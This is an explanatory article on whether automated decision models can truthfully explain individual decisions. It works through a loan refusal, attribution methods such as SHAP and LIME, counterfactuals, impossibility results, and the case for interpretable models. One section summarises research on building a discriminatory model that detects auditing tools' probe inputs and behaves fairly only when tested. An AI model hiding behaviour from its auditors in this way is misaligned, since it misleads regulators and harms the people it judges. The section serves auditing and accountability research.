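# Algorithmic transparency: can a model report how it reached a particular decision?

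## What it means for a model to account for a decision

Algorithmic transparency is the principle that people who use, regulate or live under an automated decision system should be able to see what drives its decisions. The idea goes back to the 1970s, when lenders adopted automated credit scoring, but the phrase is newer. It had entered US policy by 2015. That year the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, launched an international campaign under that name, and its president called knowledge of the algorithm "a fundamental human right" in a speech to UNESCO, according to EPIC (2017). The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, also set up a research office that year to study subjects including algorithmic transparency, Computerworld reported. A 2016 article on news media by Nicholas Diakopoulos and Michael Koliska is sometimes credited with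 coining the phrase, but it was already in use.

In *Algorithmic Accountability Reporting*, a 2014 Tow Center guide for journalists, Diakopoulos described the obstacles to algorithmic transparency. Companies guard their trade secrets, people who learn a formula can manipulate it, and complicated systems take a lot of effort to understand. He advised journalists to infer how a system works from its inputs and outputs.

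Most of that early debate concerned whole systems, but a person a model has turned down for a loan or a job usually wants a true answer about that one decision.

### One refusal and four answers

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan. The bank runs her application through a model, meaning here any computed procedure that turns facts about a case into a decision. The model gives her a score of 610, below the pass mark of 660, and the bank writes back with one word, "refused". She learns the outcome, which is what the model decided, but not why it decided that.

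She phones the bank and asks why. The bank could give her at least four honest answers, each to a different question.

The answer could be that several late payments in the past year, listed in her credit file, lowered her score. Late payments are a feature, which is an item of information the model uses about a case. This kind of answer identifies the features that mattered in her file.

The bank could instead tell a rejected applicant that it lends to nobody who scores under 660 and that it scores everybody the same way. This rule is true, but it applies equally to every other applicant, so she still doesn't know what in her own file lowered her score.

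The bank could instead tell her that she would have passed had she paid those bills on time. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation, a statement of a change to the input that would have changed the outcome. The advice is practical, but she learns nothing from it about the reasons for the decision or the reliability of the procedure, so she can follow it or ignore it but cannot examine it. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, points out that a decision usually has many possible counterfactuals, so whoever selects one gains some power over what the applicant does next. Pamuk gives the example of a child-protection algorithm that generates the changes parents must make to keep their child, such as tidying the house or moving out of it, which parents would have little choice but to obey.

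Finally, the bank could try to justify the refusal by claiming that people with her payment record default often enough that a lender may reasonably turn them down, that she has that record, and that it is why the bank refused her. This answer commits the bank to far more than the others do.

### What a justification has to show

A justification shows that the grounds for a decision were true, permissible and sufficient, and that they produced the decision. An account can fail any one of these four tests while passing the other three.

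1. The stated grounds are true of this person. Suppose the bank cites four late payments, but they belong to another customer with the same name, whose records the credit bureau has mixed into her file. Late payments are a fair thing for a lender to consider, four of them are enough for a refusal, and they did produce the 610. They just aren't hers.
2. The grounds are permissible. Suppose the model takes off 80 points for her religion, and the bank admits it. She does belong to that religion. Without the deduction she would have scored 690 and passed, so the ground was enough to sink her, and it is exactly how the refusal came about. No lender should decide on it.
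3. The grounds are sufficient for the outcome. Suppose the bank cites one late payment last March. It happened, a lender may take it into account, and it did lower her score, but by much less than the 50 points she was short. Plenty of people with a single late payment get loans from this bank. Something else brought her down as well, and the bank has left it out.
4. The grounds are the ones that produced the outcome. Suppose a loan officer, pressed for a reason, goes through her file and notices that her debts are very high for her income. They are, a lender may care about that, and the bank's written policy treats debt at her level as enough for a refusal. But the model does not use debt at all. The 610 came from other features, and the officer has found a good reason for a decision that the model reached some other way.

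Permissibility covers more than discrimination. In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, the philosopher Scott Robbins (2019) also counts irrelevant considerations, such as an applicant's astrological sign, as inappropriate. He notes that sufficiency is hard for an outsider to judge. If a bank cites an applicant's high debt-to-income ratio, she can't tell whether it was high enough to count against her without knowing about lending.

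Philosophers disagree about whether a justification must name what produced the decision. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue in *Justifiability and AI* that it need not. They separate motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favor of the act, and hold that a justification needs only normative reasons. They compare this to an appeals court, where the judge reads the trial judge's written reasons and asks whether they are sound, without investigating whether the trial judge might be a former prosecutor who favors the police. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) similarly argue in *All you need is…. justification* that fairness, trust and the ability to contest a decision depend less on seeing an algorithm's inner workings than on understanding why its decision is correct. On this view, the loan officer who searched the file for a reason has done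 nothing wrong, provided the reason is a good one.

That seems too quick. Babic and colleagues concede in a footnote that evidence of a bribe would matter to the appeals court, and a bribe is a fact about what produced the ruling, however good the written reasons. They also imagine an algorithm for allocating donor organs that weighs all the proper factors but marks down any patient who drives a red sports car. They use it to show that people can fully understand a process and rightly distrust it. But if the algorithm ranked such a patient low, a hospital could probably find respectable medical reasons for the ranking, and only an account of what produced it would reveal that the car had counted.

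The grounds that produced one decision will also produce later ones, unlike reasons that someone found afterwards. Robbins describes a chess player who picks a move because it makes the board look balanced, and the move happens to be the best one available. Nobody should take that player's advice on the next move. Robbins says much the same of an algorithm that labels a man dangerous because of his race. Even if the man is in fact dangerous, that explanation doesn't justify the label.

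A more modest version of the opposing view is still defensible. If nobody can recover the model's actual reasons for a decision, an independent justification of the outcome is worth having, as long as nobody presents it as how the model decided.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it identifies what actually produced the outcome, and plausible if it sounds right to a reader. The loan officer's remark about debt is highly plausible but not faithful at all, and the applicant has no way to tell.

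A faithful explanation can also sound absurd. Robbins imagines a diagnostic model that relies on a very specific eye color. A doctor who received that explanation would not know at first whether the model had made a mistake or had found a medical sign that nobody knew about, and somebody would have to test the link. A reader who rejects every explanation that sounds absurd will therefore reject some true ones.

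Even if the bank was right that our applicant would have defaulted, that is almost no evidence that its explanation for refusing her is true. The model can only approve or refuse, and an enormous number of different files lead to refusal. Whoever writes the explanation already knows the outcome and only needs to find grounds that fit it, which a credit file with dozens of entries will nearly always contain. A bank could refuse exactly the right people for ten years and have excellent default figures, even if it gave every one of them a false reason.

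Therefore, neither a model's accuracy nor readers' satisfaction shows that explanations of its decisions are faithful. Evidence of faithfulness has to come from other sources, such as how the model behaves when the facts of the case change, or what happens inside it during the decision.

### Kinds of model, and who writes the report

How hard it is to get a faithful explanation depends heavily on what sort of model made the decision.

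A points-based scorecard is a table that lists the points for each range of income, each length of time at an address, and so on. The bank adds up an applicant's points and compares the total with the pass mark. Anyone who has the table and the applicant's file can redo the sum and see how many points each entry contributed.

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a result. One tree is easy to follow. Lenders and others often use an ensemble, which combines the results of hundreds or thousands of trees by addition or by vote. A patient person could read any one of these trees, but the outcome depends on all of them, so no single path through the questions explains it.

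A neural network passes the input through layers of simple arithmetic. This arithmetic uses thousands, millions or more adjustable numbers, which a training procedure has set by working through examples. The influence of late payments spreads across the whole calculation and mixes with that of everything else in the file, so no line of the calculation corresponds to that feature.

A language model is a neural network trained to produce text. A bank could give it the application in ordinary words, ask for a decision, and then ask for the reasons. The model will almost always give reasons in fluent prose. A self-explanation is a model's written explanation of its own decision.

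Robbins's main distinction is between rules that people write into a program by hand and machine learning, in which a program derives its own rule from data. With hand-written rules, the reasons are in the code and stay hidden only if the owner hides them. The distinction is useful but doesn't quite match the kinds of model above. A scorecard's points often come from statistics on past borrowers, so in that sense a computer learned them, but the finished table is short enough to read.

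The applicant's explanation could come from the bank, which operates the model. The bank knows what data it collected and what policy it meant to follow, and in many places the law requires it to give reasons. If the model is a scorecard, staff can read the reasons off its table, but if it is a neural network, they may know no more than the applicant about why her application failed.

The bank could also use an outside tool, a separate program that probes the model or builds a simpler imitation of it and then reports which features mattered. Babic and colleagues call the explanations these tools produce rationalizations. In their example, Steve has applied for a loan and been refused. The tool constructs a simple formula that would also have refused him, and presents how that formula works (using his income and his debts) as the explanation. For another applicant, Stacey, the tool would construct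 a different formula. This is not necessarily a flaw, since a complicated model may really treat the two applicants differently. The more serious problem, which also arose with the loan officer, is that a formula can produce the same refusal as the model without reaching it in the same way.

A language model can also write an account of its own decision, but nothing in the way it generates text guarantees that the reasons it gives are the ones that determined the decision. People are in a somewhat similar position when they explain their own choices. In both cases, it takes experiments to find out whether the stated reasons are the real ones.

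### Publishing the system and explaining the case

A bank could publish its entire scoring system and still not have told the applicant why it refused her. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, adopts three terms from the philosopher Kathleen Creel that help explain this. Functional transparency is knowledge of the general rules that connect inputs to outputs, structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out those rules, and run transparency is knowledge of how one particular output came from one particular input. The applicant is asking for run transparency. If the bank uses a scorecard, she can work out most of this by applying the published table to herself. If it uses a neural network, even the general rules are hard to state, and researchers usually offer a simpler approximation of them.

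Publishing the source code does less than people tend to expect. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) observe in *Accountable Algorithms* that most people cannot read code and that even experts struggle to predict from it what a program will do. With machine learning, the code shows only the learning method, because the rule that decides cases is learned from data. Some systems also change from week to week or update themselves after each decision, so a description may be out of date by the time someone complains. Publishing a rule also cannot show that it was applied in a particular case, so an applicant refused by a bank may understand the rule and still wonder whether the bank used it on her.

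Conversely, the bank can truthfully tell her that it rejected her application because of late payments, while keeping the scorecard secret.

### Explaining decisions or testing systems

Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, has given a reason for all this effort. She begins with teachers in Washington, D.C., where in 2009 the city introduced a model called IMPACT to identify poor performers. Some teachers lost their jobs partly because of its scores and could find nobody to tell them why. One of their colleagues, Sarah Bax, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it could not explain.

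Vredenburgh's argument rests on people's interest in "informed self-advocacy". People need to be able to represent their interests to those who make decisions about them and to adjust their own conduct to the rules. That includes having some say in what the rules are, planning ahead under them, and getting mistakes corrected afterwards. This interest matters most in institutions that have power over serious matters and that people cannot realistically avoid, such as lenders. For it to ground a right, Vredenburgh must also show that explanations protect it better than the alternatives and impose only burdens that everyone could reasonably accept.

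Without an explanation, a layperson usually can't use evidence of unfair treatment to challenge a decision. Kyle Behm, who had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, applied for a string of low-skill service jobs in the United States in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified for them, but every employer rejected him. All the applications involved a personality test, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint based on that information alone. Vredenburgh asks us to imagine applicants like Behm whose fathers are not lawyers. Most of them would never have complained, because a layperson who learns that a test score or credit score counted against him usually can't tell what it was used as a proxy for, or whether it is a good one. He needs to know why the employer thought the score was relevant.

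Vredenburgh argues that decision-makers owe people a high-level description of the rules and the reasons for them, general facts about what sort of behavior leads to good results, and access to free experts who can help. Decision-makers usually do not have to explain the motives behind a particular decision. The Australian government, for example, used an algorithm to find welfare overpayments by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the fortnights of the year. This produced false debts for people with seasonal or irregular work. Once campaigners had publicized the general method, people could correct the mistakes without learning how their own debt notices had been produced.

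The Australian case supports Vredenburgh's main argument because the fault was in the rule. Our applicant's problem is an error in her credit file. Even if the bank's rule is excellent, studying it with an expert would not show her that four of the late payments belong to someone else. She needs to know which entries affected the decision. Vredenburgh allows for more personalized explanations when the stakes are high, and mentions mistakes in loan applications as a case where they might be due, but the main argument protects people better against bad rules than against incorrect data.

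People who prefer testing systems to explaining decisions start with the limits of what one person can check. Kroll and colleagues say most people are badly placed to review a computerized decision, even with all the information about it. Someone checking her own result will not catch errors made in other people's favor. Nor can she detect discrimination, which may show up only in a comparison of many applicants. US employment regulators, for example, look for groups whose hiring rate is 80 percent or less of the most successful group's rate, and these rates cannot be calculated from one applicant's result.

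Kroll and colleagues propose building systems that outsiders can verify. They first want procedural regularity, which means that the operator announces a set of rules and applies them consistently in every case. Cryptography can secure this without full disclosure. Roughly, the bank would seal its scoring rule in a digital envelope before any applications arrived, so that nobody could read the rule and the bank could not later change it. The bank could then prove to an applicant or a regulator that the sealed rule, applied to the applicant's file, gives 610. This would settle her suspicion that someone had singled her out. She would still not learn which features mattered, and the proof would not reveal a mixed-up file, since it takes the inputs as given. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that applying a rule consistently does not make it a good one, and that openness about the rule is no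 substitute for individual review of particular decisions.

Kim (2017) replied in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* that technical tools alone will not prevent discriminatory outcomes. The causes of bias often lie in society and not in the code, so a bank may satisfy every constraint its engineers set in advance and still discriminate. This is a reason to examine the results as well as the design.

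Robbins partly agrees with the testers. He argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it, and that many decisions don't need one. He describes software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was right 93 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for human operators, and was about 30 seconds faster. He would judge it on its accuracy, not its reasons, though he notes a worry that operators might stop trusting their own judgment. But he thinks refusing a loan does need an explanation, and he concludes that opaque machine learning should not make that decision.

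He also argues that an explanation of a loan refusal is useful only to someone who already knows which considerations are acceptable, and that a bank that knows this can write them into an ordinary program and do without machine learning. Babic and colleagues, who otherwise sympathize with him, have a good reply. A law school might be certain that only college grades and an entrance test should count, and still need data to find out how to weigh them. Lenders are in the same position. A scorecard is one way to meet his objection, because the bank chooses the features and derives the points for each from data, and anybody can read the result.

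Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) make the most direct case against a right to explanation in *No right to an explanation*. They argue that in most cases such a right would be superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or a worse way of getting what people want from it than the alternatives. They grant that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified individual decision, but think these cases are too rare and scattered to support a right. The applicant with the mixed-up file is one such case. Testing the bank's system on a hundred thousand past applications could reveal how often the credit bureau confuses two customers, and might well get the bureau to fix the problem, which would help more people than a letter to her would. But she would still need somebody to tell her that the bank had counted four late payments, because only she is likely to recognize immediately that they weren't hers.

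## What can be calculated from a model's inputs and outputs

Whether the bank's letter would mention the late payments depends on how the bank does the calculation. Suppose its model is a points-based scorecard with four features, this time including debt. Everyone starts with 500 points, and more points are better, so a person who owes a lot gets a low number for debt.

| Feature | Applicant | Average approved person | Maximum |
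|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 20 | 55 | 70 |
| Credit history | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Late payments | 40 | 50 | 100 |
| Income | 35 | 40 | 50 |
| Total, with the base of 500 | 610 | 690 | 780 |

The pass mark is still 660, so she is 50 points short.

### The main reason depends on the comparison

To work out which feature hurt her most, the bank must compare her points with somebody else's. Compared with the average approved person, she lost 35 points on debt, 30 on credit history, 10 on late payments and 5 on income. These add up to the 80-point gap between 610 and 690, and debt is the main reason for it. Compared with someone who has maximum points, she lost 60 on late payments, 50 on debt, 45 on credit history and 15 on income. These add up to the 170-point gap between 610 and 780, and late payments are the main reason. Both calculations are correct, and the scorecard gives no basis for choosing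 between them.

Each of these losses is an attribution, a number for how much one feature contributed to an outcome, measured against a chosen comparison case. The choice of comparison case matters a great deal to this applicant if the late payments in her file are a stranger's. If the bank compares her with the average approved person and gives two reasons, its letter will cite her debt and her short credit history. Both are hers, so she has no reason to suspect a mistake. If the bank compares her with the maximum instead, the letter will list the stranger's late payments first.

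Real lenders can also choose which applicants to use for comparison. US lenders must state the principal reasons for their decisions, and Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that official guidance on this rule suggests two different comparison groups: applicants who barely passed and all applicants. The problem extends beyond lending. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many failures of attribution methods to choices that their users never stated, including the choice of comparison case.

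### Sharing out a decision among features

Attribution is easy with a scorecard because the score is just the sum of the points for each feature. An applicant's debt lowers her score by the same number of points whatever her income is. In most other models the features interact, so a large debt might matter a lot for someone on a low income and hardly at all for someone on a high one. The contribution of debt then depends on which other features one has already taken into account.

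The usual solution comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the winnings of a group among its members when some of them are worth more in combination. Applied to a model, it works like this. Start with the comparison case and switch its features, one at a time, to the applicant's values. Each time, note how much the model's output changes. Do this for every possible order of the features, and average the changes that each feature brought about. The average for a feature j is its Shapley value:

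φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of features, and S is a set of features, not including j, that already have the applicant's values. The sum runs over every such set. The term v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the comparison's values. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. With the scorecard, all 24 orders of the four features give the same answer, so the Shapley value of her debt against the average approved person is −35.

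Two other rules do involve an interaction. The AND rule refuses people only if they have both a low income and a short credit history. The OR rule refuses them if they have either. Our applicant has both, and the comparison person has neither. We write 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval.

Under the AND rule, switching to her low income first changes nothing, because one fault isn't enough for a refusal. Switching to it second, after the short history, changes the output from 0 to 1. The two orders count equally, so the Shapley value of low income is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½, and so is that of short history. Under the OR rule, switching to low income first changes the output from 0 to 1, and switching to it second changes nothing. Its value is therefore ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½, and short history again has the same value.

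The applicant would therefore receive identical attributions from two banks with very different rules. If she got a raise and applied again, the bank with the AND rule would lend to her, but the bank with the OR rule would refuse her again. Splitting responsibility for the refusal in half is reasonable, but she couldn't work out from the attributions what would have changed the decision.

Each fault was necessary for the refusal under the AND rule and sufficient for it under the OR rule. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) makes a similar distinction between necessary and sufficient reasons, and finds that nearly all existing methods for generating counterfactuals produce only one type of sufficient reason.

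The two most widely used attribution tools, SHAP and LIME, work without access to the model's internals. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, estimates Shapley values. It fills in the features not yet switched to the applicant's values with values from a background sample of other people, so the comparison case is an average over many files. LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's file and runs them through the model. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to her real file most heavily, and reports the weights in that sum as attributions.

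### The smallest change that would have worked

An applicant who has been refused can ask what would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that anyone subject to an automated decision should receive an answer to this question, called a counterfactual explanation. The ideal counterfactual changes the facts as little as possible while still changing the outcome. According to *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), the approach has since become standard in machine learning for helping people understand decisions about themselves.

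The search for a counterfactual is a compromise between two aims. If x is the real file, x′ an altered one, f the model and y′ the desired output, the computer looks for the x′ that minimizes

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The squared term grows as the altered file's result gets further from the desired one, and the distance d grows as the altered file gets further from the real one. The procedure keeps raising λ, the weight on the squared term, until the result is close enough to the desired one.

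We can calculate by hand how different points would change our applicant's score. Full points for debt would add 50 and bring her to exactly 660, which is a pass. Full points for late payments would add 60 and bring her to 670. Full points for credit history would bring her only to 655, which is not enough on its own, but five more points for income would then let her pass. Raising her points for both debt and credit history to the average approved person's level would bring her to 675.

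Which of these changes is smallest depends on how distance is measured. Measured in points, they all tie at 50. Measured as a share of each feature's scale, the change to late payments is smallest, because she needs 50 of a possible 100 points there, compared with 50 of 70 for debt. Measured in time, the change to debt may be smaller, because someone with savings can pay off a debt this week, while a genuine late payment may stay on her file for years.

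Wachter and colleagues show how much the result depends on the distance measure, using a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average and entrance-exam score. The network predicted below-average grades for one black student with a grade-point average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28. They looked for the smallest change to these inputs that would make the prediction average. With a plain distance measure, the student would have needed a grade-point average of 5.3, an exam score of 28.9, and to be white. The search mostly changed the grade-point average because it has a much shorter scale than the exam score. When Wachter and colleagues divided each change by how much that feature typically varies, the student would have needed an exam score of 33.5 and to be white, with no change in grade-point average.

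The student's race appears in both answers, which is evidence that the network's treatment of this student depended on race. But Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of the ways the outcome depended on the facts.

### Advice that a person can use

A person has to act to change a value in their file, and that action may change other values too. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a lender that considers income and length of employment and tells an applicant to earn more. He finds a better-paid job, which resets his length of employment to zero, and the lender refuses him again. If he had kept his old job and waited for his annual raise, both values would have improved, and he would have needed a smaller raise than the lender told him. If nobody mentioned length of employment,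 he had no way to know that he should stay.

Our applicant could run into the same problem. Clearing her debts raises her score to exactly 660, so if she closes her oldest credit card in the process and loses one point for credit history, she fails.

The advice can go wrong in other ways. The lender may retrain its model before she reapplies, which is why Wachter and colleagues have argued for treating a counterfactual as a promise. A model may also favor people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, so someone advised to stay in a job longer could stay too long. Lenders also set interest rates, and Barocas and colleagues note that a lender could pick the counterfactual that leads to the loan most profitable for itself, and the borrower might never learn that a different change would have got her a cheaper one.

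They also see a conflict between giving people useful advice and telling them what counted against them. Counterfactuals are supposed to be useful, so they tend to pick out whatever is easiest to change. But someone who wants to know what counted against her may care most about the things she can't change. A lender whose model relied heavily on race could send applicants accurate, practical advice about savings accounts without ever mentioning race.

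The bank should tell her about at least both of the single changes that would have worked, one to her debt and one to her record of late payments. She can pay down debt but can't undo a late payment, so the first is useful to report. But she most needs to hear about the late payments, because they aren't hers. The bank doesn't know that, or whether she has savings, so it can't tell which change is more useful to her. Wachter and colleagues also favor offering several counterfactuals over one, and they list checking the data for errors among their uses. Barocas and colleagues observe that a lender that discloses enough counterfactuals will eventually reveal its model, which gives it a commercial reason to limit them.

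### What the impossibility theorems prove

The AND and OR rules showed that one attribution can fit two models that respond differently to the same change. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that this problem extends beyond such simple rules and affects every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output for the comparison cases. It is linear if, when a model just adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks, adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a straight path from the comparison case to the real one.

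Someone might try to use the attribution for income alone to guess whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the applicant's chances. The theorem implies that no method of doing so is guaranteed to beat a coin toss. Formally, specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity. If a test is guaranteed to detect at least 80 percent of the cases where a higher income hurts, it can be guaranteed to be right in at most 20 percent of the cases where it helps, which random guessing can also achieve.

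The reason is easiest to see when income is the only feature the model uses. Completeness then forces the attribution to equal the model's output for the applicant minus its average output for the comparison group. That difference doesn't show whether a little more income would raise or lower her output. With more features, the proof is similar. It starts with a model in which a little more income helps her. Changing how the model treats people with very different incomes, while leaving its behavior near her untouched, can bring the attribution to any chosen number. The same can be done with a model in which a little more income hurts her, so the two models can have the same attribution.

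The theorem applies only when the set of possible models is rich enough to allow this bending, as it is for neural networks of moderate size. It doesn't apply to linear models, where attributions do reveal the direction of the effect. It is also a worst-case result, so attributions may be more reliable for the models people actually train. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval, and compared the attributions with what happened when they changed a feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tables of data, but all of them were about as bad as guessing on images.

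They propose instead to decide exactly what one wants to know and then run the model repeatedly on altered inputs. In one example, with ten features and a model whose output can't change too abruptly, around 20,000 runs would detect more than 90 percent of the cases in which the output responds noticeably to small changes, with no false alarms. A bank that can run its own model in a fraction of a second can do this easily, but an applicant who has only the bank's letter can't.

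*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) extends the negative results to other kinds of explanation. The paper calls an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model might treat other cases more than the outcome alone does. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, because such a tree can treat any finite group of other people in any way and still produce the same attributions for the applicant. SHAP is informative if the tree's depth has a known limit.

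Similarly, knowing from a counterfactual that some altered file would have passed reveals nothing about other cases if the model can be arbitrarily complicated. A counterfactual is more informative if it is guaranteed to be the nearest file that would pass, because every closer file must then have the same outcome as the real one, but common search methods usually can't guarantee this.

One of their results applies even to models that only add up points for each feature, as the scorecard does. If the points can vary arbitrarily with a feature's value, SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly but is still uninformative. The applicant would learn correctly that her debt lowered her score by 35 points, but not how much half as much debt would have lowered it.

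An explanation of a model's decision about one person can be true of her even if it is uninformative about everyone else. But she can't check it without seeing how the model behaves on other inputs, or act on it without knowing how the model would treat her if her details changed. Günther and colleagues conjecture that only models that are already simple allow useful explanations of this sort for every case.

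### Methods that disagree

A bank that tries several attribution methods will often get conflicting explanations of the same decision. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies, and 21 of them said they had often run into such conflicts. One had seen a loan refusal where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal under one method and against it under another.

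Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets, including 1,000 German loan applications and the records of defendants whom US courts had scored with COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. Disagreement was generally stronger on the German loans, which have twenty features, compared with seven in the COMPAS data. On news articles, where every word is a feature, most pairs of methods gave the same word the same rank less than a tenth of the time. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely only when both worked with large patches instead of individual pixels.

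Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 percent of the answers, practitioners either used a rule of thumb, such as picking a favorite method, or did not know which to choose.

Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. The scorecard produced two different main reasons, both correct, because the comparisons were different. Some of the six methods measure what a tiny change would do, while others divide up the difference from a comparison case, so their results need not match. The problem arises when a letter presents one of those results as *the* reason. A practitioner can't solve this by finding the best method, either. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) compared methods on artificial and real tables of data, including credit data, and found none that was best throughout.

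*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. This may well make the models easier to work with, but two methods can agree and both miss what produced the outcome. Even if every method gives a feature a high attribution, the feature may be a poor guide to who will repay a loan. *Feature salience* (2026) disputes the widespread assumption that strongly attributed features are informative about what a model is supposed to predict.

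### Models built to mislead

A dishonest bank could build a model that hides its discrimination from LIME and SHAP. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that discriminated against real people while the two tools attributed the decisions to innocuous factors. Both tools rely on artificial files, many of which look unlike any real person's. A model that can distinguish these files from real ones can discriminate in real cases and treat people fairly when one of the tools is testing it.

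"Fooling LIME and SHAP" disguised a model that judged German loan applicants by gender alone. LIME then ranked a harmless feature, the size of the loan payments relative to income, as the most important for 91 percent of the applicants tested. SHAP ranked a feature other than gender first for 85 percent.

Models designed to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, and the German model designed to fool SHAP reached the same decision as the openly discriminatory one in only 80 percent of cases. A regulator who ignored the explanations and compared the approval rates of men and women would have noticed a serious problem. The experiment therefore supports the kind of testing that Kroll and colleagues and Kim recommend. It also means that when a lender has something to hide, an attribution that makes its model look fair is very weak evidence.

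### Whether an attribution can reveal a wrong decision

An explanation can look absurd even when the bank is honest and the method is sound. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that such an explanation gives the applicant some grounds to question the decision, but not enough to overturn it.

They separate two things a person might want after a refusal. Someone who wants recourse accepts that the decision was right and asks what to change, while someone who wants to contest it thinks it was wrong and needs evidence. They say a decision can be wrong in two ways. It may be wrong about the person, as when a bank refuses someone who would have repaid. Or it may be wrong given her data, as when her true chance of repaying, given those data, was above the bank's threshold but the model's estimate was below it.

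Suppose that, according to LIME, asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances, which conflicts with the sensible intuition that bigger loans are riskier. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if the intuition is correct and LIME's simple formula fits the model well enough, the model's estimate must be wrong for some file close to hers, though it may be right for hers. They also prove that when a counterfactual or an anchor conflicts with a correct intuition, the model must make a wrong decision somewhere nearby. An anchor is a rule, such as "debt above this level and history below that one", under which the model nearly always gives the same decision. Since almost every model makes some mistakes, a bank could admit such an error and still stand by its refusal.

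The intuition may also be mistaken. Two applicants who are identical except that one is 17 and the other 18 should get different decisions, because only the 18-year-old can legally sign the contract.

Freiesleben and colleagues then describe three kinds of evidence that ought to change the bank's mind by its own standards. One is disagreement among equally good models. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random starting numbers, and each choice produces a slightly different model. Suppose the bank trains 100 models that perform equally well, and 70 reject the applicant while 30 approve her. Whichever decision is correct, at least 30 of the models are wrong. Unless the bank has reason to think the model it uses is better than the others, the chance that it made a mistake is at least 30 percent, assuming her data are accurate.

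Another kind is a wrong entry in the file, such as records that belong to a different person with the same name, an example that Freiesleben and colleagues mention. If our applicant can show that she never paid late, her score becomes 670, and the bank can't defend the refusal without rejecting its own scorecard. The remaining kind is relevant information that the model never considers. For example, if a program flags a student for cheating, she might produce her handwritten notes and early drafts.

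None of the three is an attribution. To find the wrong entry, the applicant needs a list of the data the bank used about her, and to prove that the error affected the decision, she needs the bank to rerun the model with the correct data. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend giving people both. But few people will read a file with dozens of entries unprompted, and a letter that mentions late payments would at least tell the applicant where to look.

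### The case for models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that if useful explanations exist only for simple models, lenders could use simple models in the first place. She objects to building a complicated model and then a separate one to explain it. If the explanation matched the original perfectly, the original would be unnecessary. If it matches 90 percent of the time, it is wrong the other 10 percent, and the person reading it can't tell whether it is wrong in her case.

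An explanation can match all of a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model reached them. The news organization ProPublica fitted a simple formula to COMPAS scores, found that race helped predict them, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replies that COMPAS may well not use race. Age and criminal record are correlated with race in the data, so a formula that includes race can imitate a model that doesn't.

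Her alternative for the same task predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, or has more than three prior offenses. A computer found these rules by searching for the best short list. On data from Broward County in Florida, they were about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. Long forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks get one answer in a hundred wrong, about 73 percent of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one error.

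Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for data that come as meaningful columns, such as income and age. When her team tried different methods for predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, performance differed by at most 1 percent. Being able to read the models helped much more, because it exposed errors in the data. The equally good models that Freiesleben and colleagues describe partly support her view, since a bank choosing among many such models may find a readable one. Rudin suggests legally banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions where a readable one performs as well or, failing that, requiring reports of how well readable models perform.

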